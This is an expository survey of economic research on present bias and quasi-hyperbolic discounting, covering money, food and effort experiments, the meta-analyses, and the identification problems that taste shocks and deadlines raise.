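Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. About three quarters were below 1. The average is 0.99 if the most precise estimates dominate the weighting, and 0.95 if the true β is allowed to differ between studies. For money alone, the figures are 0.99 and 0.98, and the latter is statistically indistinguishable from 1. The overall figure of 0.95 is lower because it includes studies that used unpleasant work instead of money.

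Imai and colleagues also looked for selective reporting. If researchers or journals are less willing to publish results that go against expectation, imprecise studies will tend to appear in print only when they show a strong present bias. If all results were published, precision and the size of the estimate should be unrelated. They found that less precise estimates did tend to show more present bias, and judged the problem to be modest. Even a modest correction matters for money, though, because the uncorrected estimates show so little bias. Extrapolating to a perfectly precise study gives a β of 1.00, and two other correction methods give 0.99.

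The averages combine studies that define "today" differently. Imai and colleagues found that estimates of β for money were 0.03 to 0.05 higher when same-day payments came later in the day than when they came by the end of the session, which supports the Nairobi result. Studies that made earlier and later payments equally easy to collect also tended to report a higher β, though this pattern was less reliable. Such a pattern would arise if some earlier findings of present bias reflected inconvenience. The choice of statistical method, which economists have argued about at length, made little difference.

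Together, these results suggest a present bias of perhaps 5% to 10% for money that people can use at once, and very little for money that comes later the same day. Even this is uncertain, because two studies that paid people on the spot, Halevy's classroom experiment and one in Mali, found almost no average bias. The Mali study led the researchers to doubt that such experiments measure preferences at all.

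### Income shocks and limited credit

Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, begin with people who can borrow and save freely. Suppose two people each earn 3 this period and 3 in the next, pay no interest on loans, and value spending c at log c, so that an extra unit is worth 1/c. One has a δ of 1 and spends 3 in each period, while the other has a δ of 0.5, borrows 1, and spends 4 now and 2 later. An extra unit now is worth 1/4 to the impatient person, and an extra unit later is worth 1/2, which discounting halves to 1/4. Each person therefore values extra money equally in the two periods, and both will make the same choices in an experiment, although only one of them discounts the future. That holds even if they spend each of the experimenter's payments on the day it comes, because they have already arranged their spending to suit themselves.

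When credit is limited, a temporary shortage of cash can look like present bias. A household that normally spends $30 a week might have only $20 this week because of a medical bill, and be unable to borrow. Suppose it has no present bias and no impatience. With the same logarithmic values, an extra dollar is worth 1/20 this week and 1/30 next week, so a dollar today is worth as much as $1.50 next week. The household would take $1 today over $1.40 in a week, but would prefer $1.40 in two weeks to $1 in one. A researcher who ignored the medical bill would estimate β at 0.67. If asked again a week later, the household would wait for the $1.40, as it had planned. A household with an unusually good week would show the opposite reversal.

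Dean and Sautmann conclude that a reversal by one person does not prove present bias. Averages over many people are more informative, because if good and bad weeks come at random, reversals in both directions should roughly balance. In their model, which lets people borrow and save at rates that worsen as their savings fall, people can be less patient on average about today than about later dates only if β is below 1. But a present-biased population may still show no average bias. In a choice between money next week and money the week after, the earlier money has some extra value as insurance, because a household that has a bad week will be short of money just when borrowing is most expensive. This makes people less patient about future dates, which can offset their impatience about today.

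The data come from 1,013 poor households in Bamako, the capital of Mali. For three weeks in 2012, surveyors visited each household weekly and offered choices between an amount that day, from 50 to 400 CFA francs, and 300 francs (about 60 US cents) in a week. They also offered the same choices with both payments a week later. Because the visits took place anyway, later payments were no more trouble to collect. Between 70% and 76% of households gave the same answers for both pairs of dates. The rest split fairly evenly: 10% to 15% of households were more patient when the earlier payment was that day, and 14% to 16% were more patient when it was a week away.

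The households' finances also affected their answers. On average, they wanted between four and five francs next week for each franc today. This price rose by almost 0.3 in weeks when a household had suffered a theft, an illness or damage to its property. It fell by about 0.4 for each extra $100 of income from sources that the household could not easily control, such as rent, and was lower for households that had saved more. These patterns are hard to reconcile with narrow bracketing. But the effects are modest, since $100 was more than three times the median weekly income. A typical household's price moved by about 1.5 from week to week, so most of the variation must come from other sources, including error.

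The results from Mali and Nairobi differ on whether people keep experimental money separate from the rest of their finances. This may be partly because the Nairobi study compared different people, using a crude measure of who was short of money, while Dean and Sautmann followed the same households in Mali through good and bad weeks. Of the earlier studies Dean and Sautmann list, five found a link between people's finances and their measured patience and three did not.

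### An earthquake and a change in patience

If a shortage of money can look like impatience, it is hard to tell whether an event has changed people's preferences or only their finances. Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong (2026), in *Identifying Time Preference Shocks*, separate the two by looking at what people spend as well as what they say. Someone who becomes poorer and someone who becomes more impatient will both ask for money sooner. But the poorer person will spend the same or less than before, while the more impatient person will spend more if they have savings to draw on.

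They applied this test to the April 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, central Italy, using a Bank of Italy survey that interviewed many of the same households before and after it. To exclude the effects of financial loss, they studied households that felt the shaking but whose towns suffered no serious damage. These households received no reconstruction money. They were compared with households elsewhere in Italy that felt nothing, and with a smaller set of such households within 125 kilometres of the epicentre, whose incomes had moved in parallel with theirs.

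The survey asked about a hypothetical choice between money now and more money later, and Molnar and colleagues turned each answer into a discount factor out of 100. The average was about 92 before the earthquake, and it fell by 5 to 6 points more among the shaken households than in the comparison groups. Among households with some savings, spending on non-durable goods rose by about €2,100 a year, or 11%, after allowing for changes in income. Three years later, the shaken households still reported less patience and had run down their savings. The effects were strongest among older and less healthy people, so Molnar and colleagues suspect stress was the cause.

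The finding on stated patience is more secure than the finding on spending. In one check, Molnar and colleagues reassigned the "shaken" label to towns at random, to see how often chance alone would produce effects as large as the real ones. It did so about 1% of the time for stated patience, but 41% of the time for spending in the comparison with nearby households. The drop in stated patience is therefore convincing, but the evidence that it reflects a real change in preference, rather than something about how people answer the question, is much weaker.

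Even if the change was real, it was not necessarily a change in present bias, because the survey's one question cannot separate a fall in β from a fall in δ. The simplest reading is that people became less patient about every delay, which violates time invariance. Such a change can be mistaken for present bias in the market as well as the laboratory. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026), a theoretical paper, considers borrowers who are time-consistent but whose patience varies at random. It shows that competing lenders would offer them contracts much like those economists predict for present-biased borrowers, with worse terms for anyone who turns out to want the money sooner.

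## Evidence from choices about food, drink and work

Because people can save and borrow, their choices about money test present bias only indirectly. Choices about a snack eaten at one's desk or half an hour of dull typing test it more directly, because the pleasure or tedium comes at a known moment and cannot be moved by saving or borrowing.

People can still partly offset their choices outside the experiment. Someone who has typed for an hour may leave the laundry until tomorrow, and someone who takes an apple at four can buy a chocolate bar at five. But these substitutes are less exact than a withdrawal from a savings account, and they should make present bias look weaker than it is.

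Researchers who study choices about food and work have also been more willing to ask people to choose twice. In a revision experiment, people choose in advance and may choose again when the date arrives, as Halevy's students did, so the researcher sees any broken plans directly. The cause is harder to identify, because someone may have slept badly or developed a craving that week, a change that economists call a taste shock.

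### Snacks and hunger in Amsterdam

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, shops, a hospital and the university. Each person chose a snack to receive at a set time the following week, from apples, bananas, Mars bars, Snickers, crisps and borrelnoten, a Dutch snack of coated nuts. A week later the researchers returned and unexpectedly let people choose again. About half had chosen fruit in advance, but only about a fifth took it on the day.

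Unlike $100 sooner or $110 later, the two kinds of snack arrive at the same moment, but chocolate gives most of its pleasure at once and fruit does more of its good later. In Read and van Leeuwen's example, the healthy option is worth 25 when eaten and 200 afterwards, and the unhealthy one is worth 100 at each time. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1. On the day, the healthy option is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, so the person chooses the unhealthy one. A week ahead, all the benefits are in the future, so β halves both values to 112.5 and 100, and the person orders the healthy one.

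Hunger could produce the same switch without any present bias, and the experiment was designed to examine its effect. Half the participants made their first choice in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, and half just after lunch. Each half was then split by whether the snack would come in the late afternoon or after lunch, making four groups of 50. When the snack was due in the late afternoon, 78% of those who chose in the late afternoon picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who chose after lunch. When it was due after lunch, the shares were 42% and 26%.

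People therefore made some allowance for how hungry they would be, but their hunger at the time of choosing also affected their choices. Economists call this projection bias, the tendency to expect future tastes to resemble present ones. This forecasting mistake can make people revise a plan even if they give the present no extra weight.

Projection bias cannot easily explain the overall switch from fruit to unhealthy snacks. By design, as many people were hungry at the first choice as at the second, so mistaken forecasts should have led some people to order too much fruit and others too little, leaving the total about the same. Instead, the share who chose unhealthy snacks rose from about 50% to about 80%.

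The same balance also helps because hunger may change patience itself. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, found that hungry people discounted delayed food much more steeply, and other rewards somewhat more. A person whose patience changes with hunger violates time invariance over the course of a day. A researcher who asked everyone before lunch one week and after lunch the next could mistake the effect of the change in hunger for present bias, or miss a bias that was there.

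### Groceries at the door

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, ran a similar test with whole baskets of food. They recruited 389 customers of two grocery shops in poor neighbourhoods, 218 in Chicago in 2014 and 171 in Los Angeles in 2016 and 2017. The customers knew the study only as a free home delivery programme. Each had a budget to spend on items from a list of 20 foods, for delivery a week later. The person delivering the first order also brought some extra foods and offered up to four exchanges. Customers could have ordered any of the resulting baskets the week before, so an exchange was a change of mind rather than a response to a new option.

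About 46% of customers exchanged at least one item. After the exchanges, the average basket had significantly fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat. Random changes of mind would have left the average basket about as healthy as before. The Los Angeles study began as a replication of the Chicago study, and the main results appeared in both cities.

However, groceries are a less immediate reward than a snack, because most people eat them over several days and the β–δ model gives full weight only to what they eat straight away. Some of the exchanges may therefore have been a response to seeing the food, or to learning during the week what was already in the fridge.

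Before the later deliveries, customers could give up the chance to make exchanges, and 53% did. This was a commitment device, an arrangement by which people restrict or penalise their own later choices. Of those who had made exchanges earlier, 44% committed, against 60% of those who had not, although theory suggests that commitment should appeal to people who know they have departed from their orders. By these figures, about three in five of those who committed had kept to their first order without it. In a subsample that got the offer at random, it had no detectable effect on the food that people ended up with.

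Sadoff and colleagues think that the people with the largest self-control problems are the least aware of them, which would fit the model's naive type. But people whose tastes really vary from week to week would also make more exchanges, and they have a good reason to keep their options open. Varying tastes could explain some customers' choices, but the consistent shift away from fruit and vegetables is evidence that they don't explain all of them.

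### Dividing up dull work

*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013; journal version 2015) describes the most influential experiment on work. The researchers recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for seven weeks. One of the two jobs was to copy rows of blurred, meaningless Greek letters by clicking on an on-screen keyboard, and the other was to complete rows in the computer game Tetris. A task in either job took a little under a minute.

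In week 1, people divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. In week 2 they divided them again, without seeing their earlier answers. Each time they chose at five exchange rates, at which each task assigned to week 2 reduced the week 3 total by between half a task and one and a half tasks. A computer then picked one of the divisions at random for them to carry out. Everyone knew from the start that there was a 90% chance it would come from the second set. People who finished everything received $100 in week 7, and those who dropped out received $10. The $100 did not depend on how people divided the work, so their choices concerned only when to do it.

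Everyone also had to do ten tasks of each job every week before making any choices. This meant that people had to log in on both dates, so they could not avoid a login by moving all the work to one date. It also meant that they had just done the same small amount of work each time they chose.

The analysis covers the 80 people who finished and whose choices responded to the exchange rate in every week. On average they assigned 26.6 tasks to week 2 when they chose in advance and 24.1 when week 2 arrived, a fall of about 9%.

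Augenblick and colleagues turned these choices into an estimate of β much as in the money experiments, except that the curve now describes a cost. They assumed that doing e tasks in a day is as unpleasant as e raised to the power γ, where a γ above 1 means that each extra task is worse than the one before. Let a be the tasks for the sooner date and b those for the later one, each including the ten compulsory tasks. When the exchange rate is one for one and the sooner date is today, a person divides the work so that

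(a/b)^(γ−1) = βδᵏ

If the sooner date is in the future, β drops out. The estimates for the two jobs together were 1.59 for γ, 0.89 for β and almost exactly 1 for δ. Someone with these preferences who has 50 tasks to divide would plan 25 for each date. When the sooner date arrives, a/b becomes 0.89 to the power 1/0.59, or about 0.82, so that person would do 21 or 22 tasks and leave 28 or 29 for the following week.

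The same people also divided $20 budgets between dates three or six weeks apart. They received same-day payments in cash before leaving the laboratory. They put about 50 cents more on the sooner date when that date was the same day, but the difference could be due to chance. Their β for money was 0.99 in the three-week choices and 0.97 with the six-week choices included. Because they had the cash within minutes, a delay in same-day payment can't explain the result.

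When β was estimated separately for each person, 56% of people had a β below 0.99 for work, compared with 33% for money. Another 29% showed the opposite pattern for work, doing more on the day than they had planned. In the first round of choices, people's β for work had almost no correlation with their β for money. The two should have been correlated if they measured the same trait, so either present bias differs between kinds of reward or the money choices mostly measured something else.

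People might have cut back in week 2 for reasons other than present bias. The deadline does not seem to be responsible, because on average people made their choices about eight hours before it, and only eight of the 80 had less than two hours left. The tasks might also have turned out to be harder than people expected. β stayed below 1 when Augenblick and colleagues estimated the curvature of the cost of effort separately for each week. But that check would not detect a day on which every task was 13% more unpleasant than people had foreseen, which would produce exactly the same choices as a β of 0.89. Such days could explain the average result only if they were much more common than days on which the tasks were less unpleasant than expected.

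The best evidence against such explanations comes from a second round of the experiment, in weeks 4 to 6. At the start, people could commit themselves by giving their advance division, rather than the revised one, the 90% chance of counting. When neither option carried any extra payment, 47 of the 80 did so. Their β for work in the first round was 0.84, compared with 0.97 for the others, which was not distinguishable from 1. Someone who had merely been uncertain about the coming weeks would have wanted to keep the freedom to revise. The people who gave it up had cut back more on work when revising, which suggests that they saw the cutting back as a problem.

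This is suggestive but weak evidence for a general claim. Forty-seven out of 80 is not far from the half we would expect if people were indifferent and chose at random. When people were offered 25 cents to keep flexibility, 91% took it, and when they were offered 25 cents to commit, 90% took it. The size of a person's β predicted commitment, but whether they were classified as present-biased in the first round did not. Sadoff and colleagues estimate that inconsistency explains about 5% of the variation in commitment in this study. They found the opposite relationship among their grocery customers, and suspect that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

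### Forecasting one's own work

Choosing commitment is an indirect sign that people know about their bias. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked people directly to predict their own choices. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, both immediately and on future dates, and predicted how many they would choose when those dates came. They wanted 10% to 12% fewer tasks in the present than on any future date, which gave an estimated β of 0.83.

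Their forecasts were poor. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants understood no more than 24% of their present bias. At that upper limit, a person whose β is 0.83 expects it to be about 0.96, so they would usually plan almost as though they had no bias. Participants also wanted 4% to 12% fewer tasks when they had just finished working than when they were about to start. Like the hungry office workers, they seem to have judged their future tastes by their present state.

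Augenblick and Rabin paid all wages after the work, so every choice mixed the immediate effort of typing with the later benefit of money. To separate the two, they had to assume that people are equally present-biased about effort and money, and equally aware of their bias in each. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) objected to this assumption in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*. It is doubtful because people usually show little present bias about money.

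To avoid it, Cerrone and colleagues varied the delay before the work and the delay before the wages separately. They recruited 138 people online, of whom 115 completed three consecutive days. Each person chose how many jobs to do on each day at piece rates from 1p to 9p, with each extra job requiring more typing than the last. All wages arrived on the evening of the third day. On day 1, people could make choices about typing that day or later, but the pay was always in the future. On day 3, the typing and the pay came on the same day.

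On average, people chose 4.2 (14%) more tasks for a future day than for the present one. Estimates of β for work ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the statistical specification. Estimates for money ranged from 0.95 to 1.09 and were not distinguishable from 1, with about as many people biased towards later money as towards sooner money. The result for money is weak evidence about cash in hand, however, because people in Nairobi showed present bias when money arrived at once but almost none when it arrived in the evening.

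These participants appeared to be much more aware of their bias than Augenblick and Rabin's. They predicted that they would choose 3.1 more tasks for a future day than for the present, about three quarters of the actual gap, and their estimated β̂ (the β they expected to have) was between 0.80 and 0.88. Roughly three quarters of them foresaw the direction of their bias for both work and money. The change in method cannot explain this disagreement. When Cerrone and colleagues applied the older assumption to their own data, people looked more self-aware, so dropping it should have lowered the estimate of self-awareness.

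The order of events may explain part of it. Participants in the three-day study chose their jobs first, then did that day's typing, and only then predicted their later choices. Augenblick and Rabin found that people who have just been working want fewer tasks, so tiredness may have lowered the predictions and made participants seem better at foreseeing their own reluctance than they were. Participants were also predicting only a day or two ahead, and it may be easier to admit that one will be reluctant tomorrow than in a month.

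### How long "now" lasts

Augenblick and Rabin's finding that people wanted fewer tasks in the present than on any later date fits the β–δ model, in which value drops once and then declines very slowly. The finding doesn't show how soon the drop occurs. Augenblick (2016), in *Short-term discounting in real-effort task*, registered an experiment to measure how discounting changes over short delays, and later reported results for delays as short as two hours. About two thirds of the discounting within a week had occurred by the end of the first day.

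At a constant rate, only about one seventh of a week's discounting would fall on the first day. The standard hyperbolic curve gives a similar share when the total is small. A curve that takes 15% off the value of a reward in a week takes only about 2.5% off in the first day, or one sixth of the total. The β–δ model with a δ close to 1 and a "now" shorter than a day would put nearly all of the week's discounting on the first day. The observed share of two thirds is much closer to the β–δ prediction than to the others, but a third of the decline comes later in the week.

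Together with the Nairobi payments, this suggests that people treat the next few hours, but not the next few days, as the present. A study in which "today" means any time before midnight may therefore understate present bias, because people who choose today can still put off the unpleasant part until the evening. Experiments that gave people squirts of juice or soda have found inconsistent choices over much shorter periods.

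### Getting it over with

The evidence on work is mixed. *Task completion without commitment* (Freeman and Laughren, 2024) used the same kind of Greek transcription as the Berkeley study, but offered people a whole job to do on one day or another. Participants came from the subject pool at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Of the 101 who attended an introductory session, 82 completed the experiment, which ran online from Monday to Thursday. Each chore was to copy 40 characters without a mistake, which took the typical person about 75 seconds.

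Each job came with a schedule, such as 16 chores on Monday, 20 on Tuesday or 25 on Wednesday. Each day, participants answered "today" or "not today" for many such schedules, and one that the computer had picked at random determined what they had to do. Everyone who completed the work received $25 at the end of the week, whenever they did it. Everyone also had to log in and do one chore every day, so finishing early did not save a visit to the website.

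In schedules with only two possible dates, people chose "today" 78% of the time. Many of these choices made sense, because waiting meant more chores. But people also chose "today" in 52% of the cases where waiting would have meant fewer chores.

| Chores on the first, second and third day | Share of choices to do the job at once |
|---|---|
| 14, 20, 28 | 90% |
| 16, 20, 25 | 88% |
| 18, 20, 22 | 86% |
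| 19, 20, 21 | 89% |
| 20, 20, 20 | 79% |
| 22, 20, 18 | 56% |
| 25, 20, 16 | 49% |

*Choices between two of the three dates, from Freeman and Laughren, for the 52 people whose assigned job left them with choices to make on at least two days.*

The row with 20 chores on every day is the hardest for the theory to explain. If a job is the same size whenever it is done, anyone who discounts the future at all should put it off, with or without present bias. Yet in 79% of choices, people chose to do the chores immediately. Fitted to these data, the β–δ model gives a β of 1.54, with a margin of error from 1.11 to 1.96. Taken literally, this would mean that people care more about tomorrow's discomfort than today's, which Freeman and Laughren don't believe.

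They also tested time consistency. Suppose that on Monday a person would rather do a job on Tuesday than on Monday, and rather on Monday than on Wednesday. This implies that they prefer Tuesday to Wednesday, so if they are consistent, they should still choose Tuesday over Wednesday when Tuesday comes. Fifty of the 82 participants passed every such test, and 498 of the 598 complete sets of choices were consistent. Choices about the same job on different days also agreed 79% of the time, so time invariance mostly held.

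The consistency result is weaker evidence against present bias than it looks. Of the 50 consistent people, 29 chose to work on the first possible day every time, and four fifths of the consistent sets had the same pattern. Someone with a strong enough wish to finish a job will pass all the tests even if they also give extra weight to today's discomfort, because the wish hides that effect. The experiment clearly shows that something pushes people to act at once, but it doesn't rule out a push the other way.

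Freeman and Laughren considered several possible explanations for this. One is dread, since people may dislike knowing they still have a chore to do. In their model, dread strong enough to explain their data would also make people do more of the work early when they divide it between dates, but the opposite happened at Berkeley. Another possible explanation is the nuisance of making more decisions on later days. Someone who finished on Monday avoided at least 19 choices on Tuesday, while someone who finished on Tuesday avoided only nine. If this nuisance explained the behaviour, people should have been keener to finish on Monday than on Tuesday, but they were not.

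Freeman and Laughren's preferred explanation is an urge to get a task started, which psychologists have observed with other kinds of work. Someone who must do all of a job today or none of it can satisfy the urge only by doing it all, whereas someone who divides 50 tasks between two weeks can start today and still leave more than half for later. They also allow that people may treat any delay as a fixed annoyance, whatever the size of the job. If so, the annoyance would dominate when the job is small, and present bias would appear when people choose how much to do.

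Cerrone and colleagues' experiment supports the idea that the form of the choice matters. It too was online, lasted a few consecutive days and involved typing, but people chose how much to do, and they showed strong present bias. Differences in pay may also have contributed, since the Canadian students earned the same sum however many chores they did, while the online workers earned more for doing more. But the Berkeley students also had a fixed payment, and they still put work off.

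The Canadian design resembles many everyday cases of procrastination more closely than the others do. People usually need to finish a tax return or a referee's report, and they seldom decide how many pages to do this week at a given exchange rate. O'Donoghue and Rabin expected most people to postpone a job that takes seven hours now or eight hours two weeks later. The students in this experiment faced milder versions of that choice, with jobs that typically took about 25 minutes, and they overwhelmingly did the work. Seven-hour jobs might well be different. If the urge to finish is about the same for small and large jobs, while the extra weight on today's discomfort grows with the size of the job, present bias should outweigh that urge once the job is big enough, though none of these experiments tested this.

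### Comparing food, effort and money

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies that estimated β and δ. After they corrected for selective reporting, the average β was 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for all other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to sampling error. Present bias for real effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for other rewards such as things people consume.

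The figure for money is lower than the 0.98 or 0.99 that Imai and colleagues obtained. They included only convex time budgets, whereas the newer analysis also covers other methods, including lists of choices, which tend to show more present bias. Some of the gap may therefore reflect problems with lists, such as later payments being harder to collect. For effort, Imai and colleagues found an average β of 0.88 across nine studies, and modest signs that researchers were more likely to report low values. Cheung and colleagues found no evidence of selective reporting among the non-monetary studies as a whole.

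Present bias for effort falls between that for money and that for consumption, as one would expect if the Canadian result reflects a general tendency. People who want to avoid tedious work today but also want to be finished with it have two motives that partly cancel, and an average over many studies would show only the difference. With food, there is no wish to get it over with, so nothing hides the bias. A β of 0.75 is also an average over very different people and designs. At Berkeley, nearly three in ten people did more work on the day than they had planned, and more than half of the grocery customers accepted their orders unchanged.

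## New information and mistaken forecasts as explanations of revised plans

The Amsterdam office workers and the Berkeley students both had a week between planning and revising, during which taste shocks could have changed their minds. Researchers have mostly dealt with this problem by using averages, reasoning that random taste shocks should push about as many plans one way as the other, so only a bias could move the average. Strack and Taubinsky (2021) showed in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* that this reasoning is wrong.

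### Rare strong wishes and common weak ones

Strack and Taubinsky consider a person who has no present bias and forecasts correctly. How much this person likes each option depends on the day's circumstances, such as hunger or a heavy workload. They know how likely each circumstance is but not which will occur, so they plan for the option that is best on average. A strong preference that arises on only a few days can therefore decide the plan, even though the person will choose something else on most days. A researcher sees which option they pick each time, but not how strongly they prefer it.

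In their snack example, people have a one-in-five chance of feeling gorged on the day. If they do, they value the healthy snack 5 more than the unhealthy one. Otherwise they value the unhealthy snack 1 more. Someone who doesn't know how they will feel expects the healthy snack to be better by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so they order it. Suppose 38% of people don't know how they will feel and the other 62% do. All of the first group order the healthy snack, as do the fifth of the second group who know they will be gorged, for a total of 38% + 12%, or 50%. On the day, only the 20% who feel gorged take the healthy snack.

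These shares match those from the Amsterdam experiment. The example also matches the direction of the changes, since about 30% of people switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way. The working paper gives 38%, but a fifth of the people who didn't know feel gorged and keep their order. Most people who ordered the healthy snack as a precaution turned out not to need it.

### One set of work choices, many values of β

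The same problem affects estimates of β from choices about work. Strack and Taubinsky's second example uses round numbers close to the Berkeley results. People plan to do half of a job on the first date and half on the second. When the first date arrives, they do 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. As in the Berkeley study, the unpleasantness of doing a share x of the job rises with x^γ. But the work may be more unpleasant on one date than on the other, and people may learn this before or after they plan.

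Suppose γ is 2 and β is 1, so the person has no present bias, and the cost of doing x on a date is x² times that date's cost level. On the first date, the person sets the ratio of work now to work later equal to the second date's cost level divided by the first's. Suppose the first date's level is certain to be 1, while the second's is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Both levels average 1, so the person plans to do half the job on each date. If they then learn that the second date's level will be 0.5, they do a third of the job now, and if they learn that it will be 1.5, they do 60%. The average is about 47%, and a researcher who ignored the news would estimate β at about 0.87. If the first date's level is the uncertain one instead, the person does two thirds of the job on that date when the level is 0.5 and 40% when it is 1.5. That averages 53%, and the same researcher would estimate β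 at about 1.15.

Strack and Taubinsky calculated β under several assumptions about what people learn and when. Every value in the table fits the same choices exactly.

| What the person learns | γ = 1.59 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dates' costs on the first date | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| The first date's cost in advance, the second's on the first date | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| The first date's cost on that date, the second's in advance or later | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
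| The first date's cost on that date, and a hard date predicts an even harder one | 1.10 | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| The first date's cost on that date, and a hard date predicts a less hard one | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

*Estimates of β. The last two columns are Strack and Taubinsky's, and the first applies their formulas to the γ that Augenblick and colleagues estimated at Berkeley.*

Economists who estimate β from how people revise their division of work have generally used an equation that corresponds to the first row, where the costs on the two dates are unrelated and equally uncertain. Strack and Taubinsky consider the other rows equally plausible.

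The estimates of 0.15 and 8.17 depend on extreme assumptions, however. To produce the observed spread of choices in those two cases, the cost of the same work must vary so much that a date one standard deviation worse than typical is about seven times as unpleasant. They also require a γ of 3, well above the Berkeley estimate. With γ at 1.59, the estimates run from 0.78 to 1.10, a range that still includes a strong present bias, no bias, and a bias towards the future.

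### What revised choices can rule out

Strack and Taubinsky also ask which choices would prove that someone is time-inconsistent. Their main theorem concerns options that lie along a line, such as the share of a job to do today. It assumes that the person's preferences on any given day are single-peaked, meaning that they have a favourite and like other options less the further they are from it in either direction. This is always true when there are only two options.

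Suppose a researcher knows a person's full ranking of the options in advance and how often each ranking occurs on the day. Under the theorem, the researcher can reject time consistency only if the person ranks two options one way in advance and always ranks them the opposite way on the day. For example, someone who plans to do half a job is provably inconsistent only if they always revise the plan in the same direction, whatever happens in between.

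The reason is simple with two options. Suppose a person orders fruit but then prefers chocolate by 1 unit on 49 days out of 50. If they prefer fruit by more than 49 units on the remaining day, fruit was the better order on average. The researcher cannot rule this out, because they cannot tell from choices how strong a preference is. But if the person prefers chocolate on all 50 days, chocolate must be better on average, so the fruit order cannot be explained this way. The harder part of the proof shows that, with single-peaked preferences, a researcher who has checked every pair of options does not need to check anything more complicated.

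Strack and Taubinsky know of no revision experiment in which people reversed their choices so completely. Offering options that differ along more than one dimension, such as baskets of groceries, does not help much either. Sadoff and colleagues estimated inconsistency among their grocery customers with a statistical model in which every option has some chance of being a person's favourite on the day. Strack and Taubinsky prove that any choices with that property are compatible with time consistency.

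The theorem addresses only whether the explanation is possible, not how likely it is. A wish for fruit 49 times as strong as the usual wish for chocolate is hard to believe, but explaining the Amsterdam shares requires one only a little more than four times as strong. The explanation becomes less credible the more often people reverse in the same direction.

There is some evidence that taste shocks are large. When people at Berkeley went through the same procedure twice, Strack and Taubinsky found a correlation of −0.08 between a person's estimated β in the first round and in the second (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.15). Among the grocery customers, the tendency to switch to less healthy food had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.33 between one delivery and the next. If present bias differed greatly between people and were stable over time, these correlations should have been higher. But they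 don't show that shocks caused the average revision. If everyone had the same β of 0.9, shocks would account for all the differences between people, but present bias would still account for the average revision.

The commitment choices at Berkeley provide some evidence about who is present-biased, but not enough to measure the bias or to distinguish it conclusively from uncertainty. The average estimate of β was lower among people who chose commitment (0.86) than among those who did not (0.96). But Strack and Taubinsky calculated which values of β could fit each group's first-round choices if everyone in the group had the same β. After they dropped the most extreme fifth of the individual estimates, the range was 0.44 to 1.11 for people who chose commitment and 0.73 to 1.13 for those who did not. Both ranges include 1, the value that implies no present bias. Present-biased people may refuse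 commitment because they also value flexibility, and people without any bias may accept it out of confusion.

### Waiting until the deadline

Many people leave their tax return until the last few days, which they might do even without present bias. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, showed that researchers cannot tell from the timing alone whether someone is present-biased. In their model, a person must do a task before a deadline, and each day the burden of doing it is drawn at random from the same distribution. Someone without any bias may sensibly wait for an easy day. As the deadline approaches, fewer chances remain, so they accept worse days. If they haven't yet done the task, the probability that they do it on a given day therefore rises towards the deadline, as it does for a present-biased person.

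Heidhues and Strack prove that for any such rising pattern, and any values of β and δ, some distribution of costs produces the pattern exactly, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive. In one example, where a parking fine must be paid within 30 days, they compare a time-consistent person with a sophisticated person whose β is 0.8 and whose daily costs come from a somewhat different distribution. Both have just over a 73% chance of paying on the last day if they haven't paid before, and their chances differ by less than half a percentage point on every other day.

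A researcher who knows a good deal about the costs can still mistake a time-consistent person for a present-biased one. In another example, a time-consistent person has five days to do a task, and the researcher knows δ and the mean and standard deviation of the daily payoffs, but not the shape of their distribution. The estimate of β is about 0.82 if the researcher assumes a normal distribution and about 0.56 if they assume an extreme-value distribution, which economists often use for convenience. The normal distribution fits the data almost perfectly, so the researcher would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

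*Procrastination in the Field*, by contrast, studied about 22,000 tax filers and found that present bias fitted the rise in filing near the deadline better than exponential discounting did. Present bias also better predicted how people responded when the 2008 Stimulus Act changed their incentives to file. The prediction is more useful evidence than the fit, because Heidhues and Strack's result applies to completion times under one set of incentives. But the comparison still depends on the cost distributions that the researchers allow, and a time-consistent model with a different distribution might have predicted the response equally well.

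### Putting a price on the options

The obstacle in all these cases is that the researcher does not know how strong each day's preferences are. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show that researchers can identify time inconsistency if people price the options in a currency whose value to them does not change between the two choices.

In their snack example, a researcher asks people, a week ahead and again on the day, how much they would give up from a payment due much later to get the snack they prefer. Suppose a person would give up $1 in advance to get the healthy snack. On the day, they would give up $1 for the unhealthy snack 80% of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20% of the time. On average, the healthy snack is then worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more to them than the unhealthy one. A time-consistent person would give up that same average amount in advance, so this person is inconsistent.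 Strong preferences no longer cause a problem, because the average reflects how strong they are.

For decisions about work, the method gives β directly. When people state a wage in advance, β cancels out because the work and the wage are both in the future. On the day, the work is immediate and β discounts only the wage, so the wage they demand is on average 1/β times what they demanded in advance. If they wanted $8.30 in advance and $10 on the day, β is 0.83.

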